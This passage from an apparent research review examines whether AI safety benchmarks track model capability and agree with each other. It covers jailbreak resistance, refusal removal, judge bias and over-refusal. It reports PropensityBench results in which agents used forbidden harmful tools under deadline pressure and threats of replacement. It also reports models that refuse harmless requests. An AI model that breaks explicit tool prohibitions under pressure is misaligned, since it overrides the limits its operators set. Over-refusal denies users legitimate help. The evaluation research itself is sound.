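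This result is compatible with the weak correlation in the human competition. Many of the competitors were skilled attackers with a month to work, and the target models may not have been far enough ahead of them for capability to offer much protection. The competition also compared only leading models, while Panfilov and colleagues included very weak ones, which tends to strengthen a correlation. For developers choosing between leading models, capability is probably a poor guide to resistance against determined people. It may be a better guide to resistance against automated attacks by weaker models.

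Panfilov and colleagues forecast that human attackers will also become less effective as models overtake them in capability. They treat a human attacker as a model with an MMLU-Pro score of 0.898, which is a crude way to represent skill at manipulation. Their own data support this criticism, since the social science questions in MMLU-Pro predicted attackers' success better than the science and mathematics questions did. They also describe their findings as consistent with the 2024 safetywashing study, but in that study the more capable chat models were slightly less resistant to jailbreaks.

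### Misconduct when the means are available

A model that cannot carry out a cyberattack will pass many tests of whether it would carry one out. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) therefore gives models simulated tools that supply the dangerous ability. The models work as agents, which act by calling software tools. In each scenario, the agent has a task that it could in principle complete with either a safe tool or a harmful one. The instructions forbid the harmful tool and describe the damage it would do. The safe tool always returns an error, and up to twelve messages increase the pressure to finish, for example by shortening the deadline or threatening to replace the agent. The score is the share of scenarios in which the agent uses the forbidden tool at any point, so a higher score is worse.

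The average score under pressure was 46.9%. Of four models the researchers examined closely, OpenAI's o3 had the lowest score and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, at 79.0%, although both were among the leading models of 2025. Sehwag and colleagues conclude that general capability is largely unrelated to this propensity. In the 2024 study, by contrast, behaviour on both propensity tests got worse as capability rose.

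When asked directly, the models identified the harmful tools as unsafe more than 99% of the time, so lack of knowledge does not explain the misconduct. But the score of OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools harmless-sounding names and left the descriptions and warnings unchanged.

Capability could still affect the score, because a model that is bad at using tools might choose the forbidden tool when it is easier to use. An agent may need to collect several pieces of information before it can call the safe tool, while the forbidden tool needs no input. This could partly explain why Qwen 3 8B, a small model, used forbidden tools in 57.8% of scenarios without any pressure, compared with 2.2% for o3. Sehwag and colleagues measure competence with the tools separately, so it is possible to check for this effect.

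A correlation near zero can also result from a relationship that rises and then falls. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado et al., 2026) uses a "bi-logistic" model, which gives each item a lower and an upper limit for the propensity that suits it, whereas standard models of capability tests assume that more ability always makes success more likely. For example, an agent with too little caution deletes files without asking, and one with too much asks permission for every step. If models became steadily more cautious as they became more capable, their scores could improve at first and later get worse, and the rank correlation over the whole range might be close to zero.

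*A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) describes how testers estimate a propensity by instructing a model to behave at different points on a scale from -3 to +3 and seeing which items it then handles well. When instructed to behave at +3, a Qwen 3 model with 4 billion parameters scored about 3 points higher on three propensities and 1.6 points higher on a fourth than it did without the instruction. Instructions can therefore change a propensity score by about half the scale without further training.

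### Removing refusals and changing size

To separate the effects of safety training and capability, an experimenter can change one while holding the other roughly constant. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues did this with Qwen3.5 models in *When No Benchmark Exists* (May 2026). They isolated safety training by comparing the ordinary 9-billion-parameter model with a version from which another developer had removed the internal signal for refusing. They isolated size by comparing ordinary models with 4 billion and 35 billion parameters.

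Gautam and colleagues tested all of these models with Petri, an auditing tool from the AI developer Anthropic. In Petri, one language model questions the model being tested, and another grades the conversation on 38 qualities, each from 1 to 10. They counted the grades that changed by at least half a point and by more than chance would explain.

| What changed the grade | Number of grades |
|---|---|
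| Removing refusals only | 4 |
| Size only | 4 |
| Both | 6 |
| Neither | 3 |
| Quality never or rarely appeared | 21 |

Removing refusals changed the grade for "cooperation with human misuse", but model size hardly affected it. The general "concerning" grade worsened by more than 3.5 points without refusals and also changed with size. The grade for "unprompted bizarre behavior" depended on size. At 9 and 35 billion parameters, it distinguished ordinary models from those without refusals no better than chance. Someone who saw only that larger models had better grades for bizarre behaviour might credit safety training, but the experiment suggests that the improvement comes from capability.

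The grades were also strongly correlated. Among the 14 that responded to either change, one principal component accounted for 53% of the variation and four accounted for 80%. An auditor who reports all 38 grades therefore has far fewer than 38 separate findings.

The experiment is limited to eight Norwegian scenarios and one model family, and removing refusals changes only one part of safety training. The size comparison is also weaker than it looks, because the larger model uses only about 3.5 billion of its 35 billion parameters at a time.

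In a separate comparison, Gautam and colleagues used their own tool, SimpleAudit, which scores safety from 0 to 100. The scores depended on both the model family and the language. On three sets of English scenarios, the smallest Qwen3.5 model averaged 68 and the largest Gemma 3 model averaged 22. Between 4 and 27 billion parameters, Qwen's average rose from 68 to 84 in English and from 23 to 60 in Norwegian. Size may have helped more in Norwegian because the small model had more trouble with the language. However, the model that scored the answers was also a Qwen3.5 model, and LLM judges can favour answers like their own.

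Larger models did not always score much higher. Borealis, a family that the researchers tested for use in Norwegian public services, scored 4.6 at 1 billion parameters and 42.3 at 12 billion, but only 43.7 at 27 billion.

### When a loss of ability looks like a loss of safety

In *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (June 2026), Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues fine-tuned four small models, training each finished model for a narrow task on harmless material. They then asked the models 1,840 harmful questions and used Llama Guard, a model that Meta trained to detect unsafe text, to judge the answers. The table shows some of the results for the version of each model that did best on its new task.

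| Model and new task | Accuracy on the task, before and after (%) | Answers judged harmful, before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 4B, school arithmetic | 57.7 → 72.8 | 27.0 → 8.5 |
| Llama 8B, school arithmetic | 45.9 → 68.5 | 5.1 → 6.9 |
| Llama 1B, yes-or-no reading questions | 42.1 → 87.3 | 9.4 → 17.1 |
| Qwen 4B, multiple-choice science | 78.2 → 86.9 | 27.0 → 48.7 |
| Qwen 8B, multiple-choice science | 86.4 → 91.0 | 6.8 → 35.8 |

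All five models got better at their tasks, but the change in harmful answers ranged from a large fall to a large rise. The models trained on school science, in the last two rows, were scored as less safe because they had lost the ability to write a sensible answer. When the researchers read the answers, they found that models trained on multiple choice often replied to harmful questions with a single letter. Llama Guard labeled many of these replies unsafe, although a single letter contains no harmful information.

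Vishnubhotla and colleagues argue that researchers should choose training settings as a real user would, by how well the model does its intended task, and then measure safety. They also want every safety result to come with a measure of whether the answers are coherent, for which they use perplexity (how improbable the text is according to another language model). These steps would not settle every disagreement between safety tests, since Llama 8B looked safer after arithmetic training on one set of harmful questions and less safe on another.

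They also found no fixed trade-off between safety and capability. They tried SafeLoRA, a method that limits how far fine-tuning can move a model away from its safety training. In the safest version of Llama 8B trained on arithmetic, SafeLoRA cut harmful answers from 6.9% to 2.5% but lowered accuracy from 68.5% to 49.7%. For Qwen 4B on the same task, it improved both safety and accuracy.

Lack of ability lowers the safety score here but raises it on MASK. If some of the models tested struggle to do the task at all, the correlation between safety scores and capability may mostly reflect how the test scores failed attempts.

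### The pattern by type of score

Scores on tests of dangerous knowledge still follow general capability closely. On the UK AI Security Institute's biology questions, models first outperformed researchers with doctorates in 2024, and in 2025 they did so by up to 60%. The other types of score vary much more in how they relate to capability. In this table, "rises" means that more capable models look safer.

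| Type of score | As capability increases | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate beliefs | Rises strongly (0.87 with compute) | None reported |
| Honesty under pressure | Falls (-0.60 with compute) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied much less often than most leading models |
| Resistance to human attackers | Changes little (about 0.31) | Heavily defended subjects, such as biology |
| Resistance to attacks by other models | Rises, especially once the target is ahead of the attacker | Four early Llama models resisted better than predicted |
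| Avoiding misconduct with dangerous tools | Changes little | Qwen 3 8B did badly even without pressure |
| Safety in audited conversations | Often rises with size within a family | Small Qwen models outscored large Gemma models in English |

Developers' choices about safety training probably explain most of the exceptions, and can outweigh large differences in capability. The result for Qwen 3 8B is harder to interpret because it could reflect weak safety training, poor use of tools or both.

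## Whether benchmarks of the same safety concept rank models alike

Readers tend to take a developer's result on a single bias benchmark as a measure of the model's bias in general, which is reasonable only if other bias benchmarks would rank the model about the same. Desai and colleagues tested whether benchmarks of the same concept rank models alike for seven safety concepts and four capability concepts, using the 48 benchmarks left after their exclusions.

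They looked up what each benchmark's makers claimed it measured and gave benchmarks with similar claims the same label. For example, they labelled both a test of "safety discrimination capabilities" and a "content safety dataset" as safety detection, which means recognising unsafe text. The other safety labels are refusal, over-refusal (refusing harmless requests that look harmful), bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. The capability labels are reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarization.

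### Agreement within and between concepts

Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation for each of the 1,128 pairs of the 48 benchmarks, then averaged separately over pairs with the same label and pairs with different labels. They calculated the margins of error by resampling the panel's 31 model families, so a result that depended on a single family, such as the four Falcon 3 models, would have a wide margin.

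On average, correlations between benchmarks of the same capability concept were 0.29 higher than those between benchmarks of the same safety concept. Many pairs of refusal, safety-detection or bias benchmarks had near-zero or negative correlations. The gap was 0.21 among the 27 models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among the 26 newer ones, so old, weak models do not explain it.

Apart from summarization tests, capability benchmarks with different labels correlated as strongly as those with the same label. Reasoning tests correlated as strongly with knowledge tests as with each other, so the high correlation among them is not evidence that they measure reasoning in particular.

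Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated slightly more strongly with capability benchmarks than with one another. Their average absolute correlation with capability benchmarks was 0.04 higher than with benchmarks of other safety concepts.

Some of the disagreement arises because the benchmarks test different things. Among the safety-detection tests, Aegis has a model classify text as safe or unsafe, while Civil Comments has it identify rude or disrespectful comments. A polite request for a bomb recipe is unsafe but not rude. Among the bias tests, DiscrimEval measures whether a model's decisions change with a person's race or gender, while another test gives higher scores to models that treat groups differently where the situation calls for it. A model that always ignored race and gender would do well on DiscrimEval and badly on the other test.

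### One shared trait or two

Two benchmarks can rank models alike even if they measure different things, so Desai and colleagues also analysed individual answers. They could do this for the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer simply as right or wrong. They used the simplest formula from item response theory, which gives each AI model a trait θ and each item a difficulty b:

P(right answer) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

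A model has a 50% chance of answering an item correctly when its trait equals the item's difficulty, and a 73% chance when its trait is one unit higher.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers fitted this formula once with one θ per model for both benchmarks and once with a separate θ for each benchmark. They held back 20% of the answers and measured how well each version predicted them using AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. If two benchmarks measure the same trait, separate θs should predict the answers hardly any better than a shared one.

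| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Two knowledge tests | 0.002 |
| A knowledge test and a reasoning test | 0.011 |
| Two capability tests with the same label | 0.012 |
| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| Two reasoning tests | 0.016 |
| An unsafe-behaviour test (reversed) and a capability test | 0.016 |
| Two refusal tests | 0.021 |
| Two safety tests with the same label | 0.032 |
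| A refusal test and an over-refusal test | 0.062 |

A gain of 0.032 means that using separate traits instead of one shared trait puts about 3 more of every 100 pairs of right and wrong answers in the correct order. Gains are small partly because much of the prediction comes from item difficulty, which both versions include, so comparing rows is more informative. A single trait fits answers to an ethics test and a capability test about as well as it fits answers to two capability tests, but it fits answers to two safety tests with the same label much less well. The largest gain is for refusal and over-refusal, which tend to rank models in opposite orders.

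The margins of error for these figures are very narrow (0.0319 to 0.0326 for safety tests with the same label), but they come from resampling the questions, not the models. A different set of models could therefore change the figures by more than these margins.

In a few cases the item-level results contradict the rank correlations. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a rank correlation of 0.57 with a test of matching database records. Giving each of these two tests its own trait improved the AUC by 0.063, about as much as it did for refusal and over-refusal. Ranking models similarly is therefore weak evidence that two tests measure the same property.

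### A bias test that behaves like a reasoning test

Desai and colleagues also checked whether some benchmarks were labelled with the wrong concept. Their relabelling statistic is a benchmark's average correlation with tests of a proposed new concept minus its average correlation with the other tests of its current concept, ignoring the signs of the correlations. A positive value favours the new label.

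For BBQ accuracy, the change from bias to reasoning gave 0.15 (95% interval 0.07 to 0.23). One of BBQ's ambiguous questions is whether Maria or John is strong, given only that they often go to the gym together. A model might answer "John" because it associates strength with men, or because it reasons badly. The accuracy score also includes BBQ's answerable questions, on which scores correlated strongly with capability in the 2024 safetywashing study.

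DecodingTrust-Fair, another bias test, had a statistic of 0.14 in favour of the label "knowledge". In this test, a model predicts from details such as age, education, race and gender whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, and loses marks if its predictions differ between groups. A model that knows more about actual income gaps may predict larger differences and so score worse, which would explain why the test correlates negatively with knowledge. OR-Bench, an over-refusal test that the researchers included as a check, clearly belonged under its existing label.

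By this statistic, BBQ correlates more strongly with reasoning tests than with other bias tests, partly because those other tests correlate so weakly with any test labeled as measuring bias. The result still matters in practice because BBQ accuracy was the only bias benchmark that OpenAI reported for GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in February 2026.

### Shared design

Desai and colleagues found that, in bias benchmarks with separate scores for race and gender, results depend more on the benchmark than on the group. Scores from the same benchmark for different groups correlated 0.72 higher, on average, than scores from different benchmarks for the same group. This difference was the largest effect in their study and was about as large in older models as in newer ones. If gender bias were a stable property of a model, we would expect the opposite pattern, with BBQ's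 gender score agreeing better with DecodingTrust's gender score than with BBQ's own race score.

*Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025) ranked five models for bias using three methods that covered the same nationalities, and the rankings differed. The first method was BBQ. In the second, an LLM judge rated replies to loaded questions, such as why people of some nationality act so entitled. The third used a program that rates how positive a text is to check whether a model wrote more warmly about some nationalities than others. Llama 3.1 8B came last on BBQ, second with the judge and third in the warmth comparison.

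Llama's caution may account for the difference. In one BBQ item, the speaker has brought a British friend and an Iranian friend to an event, and wishes that only the Iranian had come because the other was rude. Asked who is rude, Llama replied that the question was not answerable, while BBQ's answer is the British friend. Reluctance to generalise lowers a model's score on BBQ but tends to raise its scores from the judge and on the warmth measure. With five models, though, such a change in ranking could easily be due to chance.

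To compare the effects of format and concept, Desai and colleagues took the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks and fitted a regression to their pairwise correlations:

correlation = constant + β₁ × (same concept) + β₂ × (same format)

The researchers distinguished three formats: multiple choice, written answers that must match a reference exactly, and written answers that an LLM judge grades. Sharing a format and sharing a concept both predicted higher correlations between benchmarks, but format was the stronger predictor, with a coefficient of 0.275 against 0.138 for concept. When they distinguished only between benchmarks with and without an LLM judge, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the coefficient for concept fell to -0.058, which is indistinguishable from zero.

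The second result is easy to overread because, among these three concepts, every benchmark with an LLM judge tests refusal, so the data contain no pair in which a judge grades tests of different concepts. The only refusal benchmark without a judge is the multiple-choice part of SG-Bench, and its rankings were closer to those of other multiple-choice tests than to those of other refusal tests. A model may pick the safe option from a list and still comply with a harmful request when writing its own answer. The regression is therefore good evidence that choosing an answer and writing one are different tests of safety, but not that LLM judges make unrelated tests agree. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) recommends testing in both formats because a model's measured safety can depend on the format.

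### How a common judge can create agreement

Judges could still have such an effect. Suppose two tests measure unrelated properties X and Y, and the same LLM judge grades both. Suppose also that the judge gives higher marks to some models because of S, a feature of their writing style that has nothing to do with safety. The scores are then

score on the first test = X + k × S

score on the second test = Y + k × S

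where k is the strength of the style effect. If X, Y and S are uncorrelated and vary equally between models,

correlation between the two scores = k² / (1 + k²)

A style effect half as strong as the real property (k = 0.5) produces a correlation of 0.20, and an equally strong one (k = 1) produces 0.50. Using different judges can also lower the correlation between tests of the same property. If both tests measure X but their judges respond to unrelated features of style, the correlation is 1 / (1 + k²), which is 0.80 for k = 0.5 and 0.50 for k = 1. At k = 1, two tests of different properties with a common judge would correlate as strongly as two tests of the same property with different judges.

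A judge's errors change the ranking only if they favour some models over others. A judge that marked every model down by the same amount would leave the ranking unchanged.

Some known errors by LLM judges could favour particular models. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, warns that models often format refusals differently from other answers, which can distort a judge's scores. It also cites evidence that judges favour text from related models. *Safer or Luckier?* (2025) reports that answer length had little effect on safety judgments, although it is a common source of error when LLMs judge general quality.

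Benchmark scores also depend on the instructions given to the judge. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) tested 12 versions of the instructions for one judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and the share of answers judged harmful varied substantially from version to version. Two benchmarks could therefore apply different standards even if they use the same judge.

Desai and colleagues tested whether their choice of judge affected the results by replacing Qwen3-30B, which judged four of their benchmark suites, with Llama 3.3 70B. None of the main results changed by more than 0.06. The other judged benchmarks had their own judges, such as Llama Guard for SG-Bench. One judge's peculiarities therefore cannot explain most of the findings. But the four suites still shared a judge after the change. Giving each suite a different judge would better test how much agreement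 a common judge creates.

Using different judges would not remove errors they share, and even judges from different developers can make the same mistake. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) compares automatic judges from several model families on answers in different languages. Nearly all of them gave some of their highest scores to Hindi, Hebrew and Arabic, and some of their lowest to English, French, Spanish and Italian. Scores by language correlated at 0.59 for two judges built on the same Llama model, and much less for some pairs from different families. This bias would not change a ranking in which every model answered in the same language.

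### Unclear answers from small models

A judge also has to decide how to score an answer that is neither harmful nor a refusal. For small models, this decision can determine the ranking. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Shaik, Li and Luo (2026) tested 26 models with up to 4 billion parameters on five suites. Four consist of harmful or risky requests: AirBench, SALAD-Bench, HarmBench and Simple Safety Tests. The fifth is BBQ. On the request suites, a safe answer scores 1, a harmful one 0 and an ambiguous one 0.5.

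The rankings differed between suites. Rank correlations calculated from the average scores that Shaik and colleagues list for each model are about 0.72 between AirBench and HarmBench, 0.56 between HarmBench and SALAD-Bench, and 0.32 between AirBench and SALAD-Bench. GPT-4o judged AirBench and HarmBench, while a specialised model judged SALAD-Bench, so a shared judge may have increased agreement between the first two. The scoring of SALAD-Bench could also explain the pattern. Its judge gives a probability of harm, which the researchers converted to the three-point scale with different cutoffs for each model, and this could have changed the order of the models.

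Ambiguous answers were very common. On HarmBench, GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model not trained to follow instructions, gave harmful answers to 1% of requests, refused 13% and answered the other 86% ambiguously. Qwen 2.5 1.5B, a newer model, gave harmful answers to 13% and refused 77%. GPT-2 therefore scores higher than Qwen if ambiguous answers count as safe (99% to 87%), but lower if they count as harmful (13% to 77%).

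Across all 26 models, these two ways of counting produce HarmBench rankings with a rank correlation of about zero, so two teams with the same answers and labels could publish unrelated rankings. GPT-2 is hardly safe in any useful sense, since it mostly fails to answer the request.

Shaik and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with Llama 3.1 405B as judges of 16 of the models. The two judges gave the same label to 75% of the HarmBench answers and opposite labels, one safe and the other harmful, to only 4%. Most disagreements were about whether an answer was ambiguous. Simple Safety Tests, a set of 100 short and obviously unsafe requests, produced few ambiguous answers, and its ranking of the models hardly depended on how the researchers counted them.

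Ambiguity was more common when answers were disjointed or strayed from the request. It was much rarer on AirBench in models with 7 billion or more parameters, so it explains little of the disagreement between benchmarks on strong models. But a panel with many very small models can make safety benchmarks look more inconsistent than they would be for the models most people use.

### Earlier disagreement among fairness metrics

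Researchers found similar disagreement among fairness metrics for the language models that came before chatbots. *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations* (Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues, 2022) compared these metrics on 19 models, including versions of BERT and GPT-2. Intrinsic metrics test the model itself, for example whether it assigns a higher probability to a stereotyped sentence than to the same sentence with a different adjective. Extrinsic metrics test its behavior in a task, such as how negatively it writes about different groups. Developers hoped that the quick intrinsic tests would predict bias in later uses.

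Intrinsic and extrinsic measures of bias mostly did not rank models alike in a study by Cao and colleagues. The correlations between StereoSet, an intrinsic measure of stereotyping, and two extrinsic measures ranged from -0.32 to 0.10, and none was statistically significant. The researchers then tried to make the metrics more comparable. One intrinsic metric compared how closely a model associated each group with pleasant and unpleasant words, while the extrinsic metric measured toxic language. When they replaced the pleasant and unpleasant words with non-toxic and toxic ones, the correlation for race stayed at 0.41, while the correlation for gender rose from 0.21 to 0.91, although that figure comes from only 12 models.

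Other fixes helped less. Restricting StereoSet and one extrinsic metric to the same four racial groups raised their correlation from -0.08 to 0.19. Using the same source of text for StereoSet and the other extrinsic metric raised their correlation from -0.18 to 0.02. Neither of the resulting correlations differed reliably from zero.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021) compared five models and found that some intrinsic metrics correlated strongly with bias on a task that used people's biographies. CrowS-Pairs, which also appeared in the 2024 safetywashing study, correlated less well. Part of the disagreement came from the metrics' sentence templates.

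### Poor tests or many-sided concepts

Low agreement could mean that some of the tests are bad, or that the label they share covers several separate properties. Desai and colleagues illustrate the second possibility with the Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborns. It adds up ratings of five signs, including heart rate and muscle tone. These need not correlate with each other, and a lack of correlation would not be a reason to drop one of them.

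If benchmarks of the same concept disagree because the tests are bad, then correcting the scoring, matching the groups that the tests cover and using more reliable judges should raise the correlations. A bad test may also correlate with something it was not meant to measure. If the benchmarks disagree because the concept has many aspects, these repairs should do little to raise the correlations between tests of different aspects, while tests of the same aspect should correlate well. Each test should also predict how models behave in the situations it represents.

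The item-level results rule out one version of the bad-test explanation, that safety benchmarks give mostly random results. If they did, a separate trait for each benchmark would not predict the held-back answers better than a shared trait. Each benchmark must therefore measure something fairly consistent, but this could be a skill or an answering habit rather than the property it is named after.

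There is good evidence that bias benchmarks measure bias poorly. BBQ accuracy correlates with reasoning ability, and scores for the same group hardly agree between tests. This lack of agreement is also evidence against dividing bias into types such as gender and racial bias, since tests of the same type should then agree. Bias might still divide in another way, for instance between the decisions a model makes and the way it writes about people. The 2022 study suggests that such a division could work, because agreement on gender bias improved greatly after the researchers made both metrics measure toxicity.

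"Unsafe behaviour" is the clearest example of an overly broad label, since it covers both hazardous knowledge and flattery. Safety detection has a similar problem because its benchmarks define unsafe text differently.

Refusal benchmarks also differ in their subjects. Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks*, compared the prompts in five safety datasets. They represented each prompt's meaning as a list of numbers, which they used to group similar prompts into six clusters, on subjects such as self-harm, illegal weapons and private information. The WildGuardMix dataset concentrated on self-harm and GretelAI on privacy. Typical prompts in these two datasets were more than 700 characters long, compared with 55 to 136 in the other three.

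The clusters were moderately distinct, with a silhouette score of 0.47, which means that a prompt's average distance to others in its own cluster was roughly half its distance to the nearest other cluster. The score measures separation between subjects, not between datasets, which overlap in many places. Bennion and colleagues tested no models on the prompts, so their results do not show whether a model that refuses requests about weapons also refuses requests for private data. If models often refuse one and not the other, refusal benchmarks with different subjects will give different results even if each is accurate. Comparing scores subject by subject, with the same format and judge, would show how much of the disagreement among refusal benchmarks comes from differences in subject.

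## Strict refusal as a shared cause of high and low safety scores

Refusal benchmarks on different subjects can rank models similarly if the models differ in refusal strictness, their general readiness to refuse. A model that refuses any request that sounds alarming will score well on benchmarks about weapons, self-harm and private data. But it will score badly on over-refusal benchmarks, because it also refuses harmless requests, such as a shopkeeper's question about which shoplifting methods to watch for.

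### Refusing more without judging better

Suppose a model refuses 60% of harmful requests and 10% of harmless ones that look harmful. Its developer then raises both refusal rates by 20 percentage points.

| | Harmful requests refused (%) | Harmless requests refused (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60 | 10 | 50 |
| After | 80 | 30 | 50 |

The model's score on a harmful-request benchmark rises by 20 points, and its score on an over-refusal benchmark falls by 20. The gap between its refusal rates on harmful and harmless requests, called Youden's J, is still 50 points, so by this measure the model is no better at telling the two apart.

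Signal detection theory, a method from psychology, gives strictness and judgement a number each:

d′ = z(share of harmful requests refused) − z(share of harmless requests refused)

c = −½ × (z(share of harmful requests refused) + z(share of harmless requests refused))

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard normal curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The discriminability d′ is higher for a model that separates the two kinds of request better, and the criterion c is lower for a stricter model. In the example, c falls from 0.51 to -0.16, while d′ changes much less, from 1.53 to 1.37. d′ falls because the step from 10% to 30% is longer on the normal curve than the step from 60% to 80%.

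*System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies this method to system prompts, the instructions a model receives before the user's first message. As the title indicates, these instructions change strictness more than judgement. *OR-Bench* (Cui, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) had already tested four models with an instruction to be safe as well as helpful. With it, GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose from 62% to about 97% on harmful requests and from 12.7% to about 68% on harmless ones, so its d′ stayed at roughly 1.4. Mistral Large responded better, refusing about 20 percentage points more of the harmful requests and only 10 points more of the harmless ones.

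New versions of a model can also become stricter without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) gave 19 models sets of three matched protein design tasks that differed only in the target protein. The protein came from the human body, a serious pathogen, or an organism or toxin in the most dangerous class (the "dual-use" tasks). Grok 4.20 had the highest J, at 0.787, but only the seventh-highest refusal rate. Claude Opus 4.7 had a J 65% lower than earlier versions and was no better at detecting the dual-use tasks, so it probably refused more of the harmless ones.

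This J counts refusing a dual-use task as correct, which is debatable. One task is to design a protein that binds to a bacterial toxin, and such a protein might be a useful treatment. Weidener and colleagues work for a company, Applied Scientific Intelligence, and study refusals mainly as an obstacle to legitimate research.

### Safety against over-refusal across models

In 2024, strictness accounted for most of the differences between models' scores on both kinds of test. Cui and colleagues tested 32 models from eight families on 600 harmful requests and about 1,000 difficult harmless ones. The two refusal rates had a rank correlation of 0.89. The correlation becomes -0.89 when both tests are scored so that higher is better, as elsewhere in this reference.

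Successive versions of a model often moved along this line. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused 57.4% of the harmless requests in its March 2023 version and 12.7% in its January 2024 version, but the later version also answered more than a third of the harmful ones. Gemini moved in the opposite direction, from refusing 9.7% of the harmless requests in version 1.0 Pro to 88.0% in version 1.5 Pro, and became much safer on the harmful ones. The GPT-4 models were an exception, because they refused far more harmful requests than the last GPT-3.5 Turbo without refusing many more harmless ones.

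A language model produced the harmless requests by rewriting harmful ones, and three other models voted on whether the results were safe. For the difficult set, Cui and colleagues kept only requests that at least three leading models had refused. This selection inflates the refusal rates, though models within a family ranked in mostly the same order on the full set of 80,000 requests.

Later studies differ on the size of the correlation. *SSP-Bench* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.836 between safety scores and over-refusal rates. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) found almost no correlation (-0.099) across 72 models between carrying out harmful instructions and refusing harmless ones. But it found correlations of -0.893 among seven Claude models and -0.821 among seven Gemini models, so in those families the models that carried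 out fewer harmful instructions tended to refuse more harmless ones.

A simple model can reproduce both patterns. Give each AI model a readiness to refuse, R, and a discernment, D, so that

share of harmful requests refused = R + D

share of harmless requests refused = R − D

If R and D are uncorrelated across the panel, then

correlation between the two refusal rates = (variance of R − variance of D) / (variance of R + variance of D)

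A correlation of 0.89 would mean that the variance of R is about 17 times that of D. If the two variances are equal, the correlation is zero, even though every model's strictness affects both of its scores. Models in one family probably have similar discernment and differ mainly in strictness, which would explain why the trade-off appears within families but not across the whole panel. The robot study interprets the lack of correlation as a sign that models with few violations did not achieve this by refusing indiscriminately. That may be true of many of them, but the lack of correlation alone cannot establish it.

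The way of scoring harmful requests matters too. Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, found a correlation of -0.032 between over-refusal and harmful compliance in 21 open models. They counted a response as harmful only if it had unsafe content, so a model could pass by answering a harmful request in a harmless way. Their results on OR-Bench include models of every kind:

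| Model | Harmless requests refused (%) | Harmful requests answered unsafely (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.12 | 0.30 |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.26 | 29.71 |
| Airavata 7B | 40.70 | 11.70 |

Llama and DeepSeek fit a trade-off, but Qwen did well on both measures and Airavata, a model for Indian users, did badly on both. Several models almost never gave an unsafe answer, so safety varied little among them and could not correlate strongly with anything. The study's two LLM judges also agreed much more about over-refusal than about harmful compliance. The results are good evidence that a model can be safe without being strict, but they do not contradict the 0.89 correlation, which is between two measures of refusal.

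### Eight benchmarks and one formula

Strictness is easy to identify as a shared cause when there are only two scores, but with more benchmarks, researchers have to infer how many traits the scores reflect. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (August 2026), Rivera, Shah and colleagues did this using the scores of 192 chat models on eight safety benchmarks. The models ranged from small open ones to commercial ones such as GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. Two of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute.

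They removed the items on which every model got the same result, which left 5,067 of 5,255. They then fitted the two-parameter formula of item response theory to each benchmark:

P(x = 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (θ − b)))

Here x is 1 if the model gives the answer the benchmark rewards and 0 if not. θ is the model's latent trait, which Rivera and colleagues call its ability, and b is the item's difficulty, as in the simpler formula that Desai and colleagues used. The new parameter a, the item's discrimination, determines how sharply the chance of the rewarded answer rises as θ passes b. If θ is one unit above b, the chance is 62% when a is 0.5 and 95% when a is 3. The simpler formula in effect sets a to 1 for every item. Rivera and colleagues rejected it because their estimates of a varied about tenfold within each benchmark.

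Calling θ "ability" can be misleading. HarmBench rewards refusal, so a high θ on HarmBench means that a model tends to refuse the benchmark's requests, for whatever reason.

With fewer than 200 models, an item can seem to discriminate well by luck. Rivera and colleagues checked for this by fitting the formula separately to each half of the panel. On AdvBench, the 25 most discriminating items in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. They therefore used a version of the method that pulls extreme estimates towards ordinary values, which raised the share to 68%.

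### Two or three factors

Each model now had eight values of θ, one per benchmark. Rivera and colleagues ran a factor analysis on the 134 models that had a valid grade for every item, and allowed the factors to correlate. One factor explained 47% of the variance between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They chose three, partly because a common fit index reached its usual threshold of 0.95 only with three factors (0.97, against 0.88 with two).

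| Benchmark | What it tests | Grading method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Specially trained LLM | Refusal strictness |
| Adversarial Humanities Benchmark (AHB) | Refusing harmful requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests | LLM judge | Refusal strictness, reversed |
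| TruthfulQA | Giving true answers | Similarity to reference answers | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm in health | Search for set phrases | Contextual harm |

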